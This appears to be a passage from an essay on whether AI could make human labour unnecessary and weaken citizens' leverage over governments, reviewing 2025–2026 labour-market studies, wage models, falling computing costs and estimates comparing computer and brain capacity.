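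Voters would be in the strongest position if they acted while governments still needed them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, with a large public fund and strict rules on spending it. Its example shows that good institutions can withstand large oil revenues. But Norway also kept its workforce and its income taxes, so it doesn't show that a democracy could survive if the government no longer needed its people's work or taxes.

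### The labour market in 2026

So far there is little sign that people are becoming unnecessary. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's effects on the labour market as "relatively muted" despite much greater use. The paper, published by the Anthropic Institute, offers three scenarios for the United States in 2030 without giving the likelihood of each. In the table, "office workers" includes managers, professionals and sales staff.

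| Scenario | Size of the economy compared with no AI | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% larger | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8.3% larger | Employment of office workers falls by about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% larger | Nearly one in five office workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% |

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the data for 2026 cannot show which one is coming. In the extreme scenario, wages for other workers, such as electricians, end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robots, which could threaten those jobs too.

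The best-known evidence of harm concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use payroll records to compare jobs where AI can do much of the work with jobs where it can't. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment among more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew, and they found no similar fall across the whole workforce.

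It makes sense that beginners would suffer first, since employers often give them the routine tasks that AI does best. But the fall began in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers try to account for problems at particular firms, but this can't rule out every other cause. If AI is responsible, the effect could grow, because companies that hire no beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff and have more reason to use machines.

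Other researchers have found no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked official records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accounting and programming. They found no significant change in earnings or hours in any of these occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This is strong evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but those systems were much weaker than the agents of 2026. Danish employers may also react differently from American ones.

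Counting jobs can miss a loss of bargaining power. In a model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46% when AI of average human ability arrives, yet employment does not fall. Korinek likewise expects wages to fall more than employment in the long run, because most people need to work and will accept lower pay if they have to. In the model in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026), by contrast, AI makes difficult jobs simpler, so less skilled workers can compete for them. Average wages rise and inequality falls in this model, whether AI progresses slowly or quickly.

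Labour's share of income may be a better warning sign than jobs or wages, because it shows how much the economy depends on workers. In the United States it is still about 60%, close to where it has been for a century. Kulveit and colleagues also want governments to track how many major decisions companies leave to AI, which could change well before the labour share does.

### Cheaper computing without superintelligence

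People could become unnecessary without anyone building a superintelligence. Machines would only have to match ordinary workers in most jobs and cost less. A ban on large training runs would not prevent this if existing models were good enough, because companies could keep running them on more and cheaper chips.

Falling computing costs would lower the maximum wage people could earn for work that machines can also do. At the rate found in *The Price of Progress*, a task that costs $50 in computing today would cost $0.50 in two to three years. Better hardware alone would take about 18 years to cut the cost that much, so cheaper chips also help make human workers unnecessary, but much more slowly than better methods do.

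The amount of computing matters as well as its price. Restrepo uses estimates that a brain does 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains do about 10^26 to 10^28. He puts the world's computers at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate that is probably too low now. If the world's computing power doubled every year from that level, it would match all human brains in 16 to 23 years. If machines also needed as much calculation as brains to do the same work, labour's share of income in his model could then be no more than half, and about seven years later at most 1%. If a brain does 10^13 operations a second, as Moravec estimated, machines would catch up in about six years.

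These dates assume that somebody finds software for every kind of work. Until then, extra computing power can help workers by giving them better tools and making the tasks only they can do more valuable. Restrepo finds that when chips are scarce, machines take over gradually and total wages rise along the way. If chips are plentiful, companies can automate a job as soon as someone finds a method, and the workers' pay may drop at once. People would have less time to react if the world built up a large supply of chips before it had the software.

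Cheap computing would remove people from the jobs that give them power over the state only if governments decided to replace their soldiers and judges. Kulveit and colleagues expect military rivalry to push governments towards doing so. The agreement that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, counters that pressure. It does not limit computing power, but if both countries keep to it, neither can gain an advantage by removing people from those decisions.
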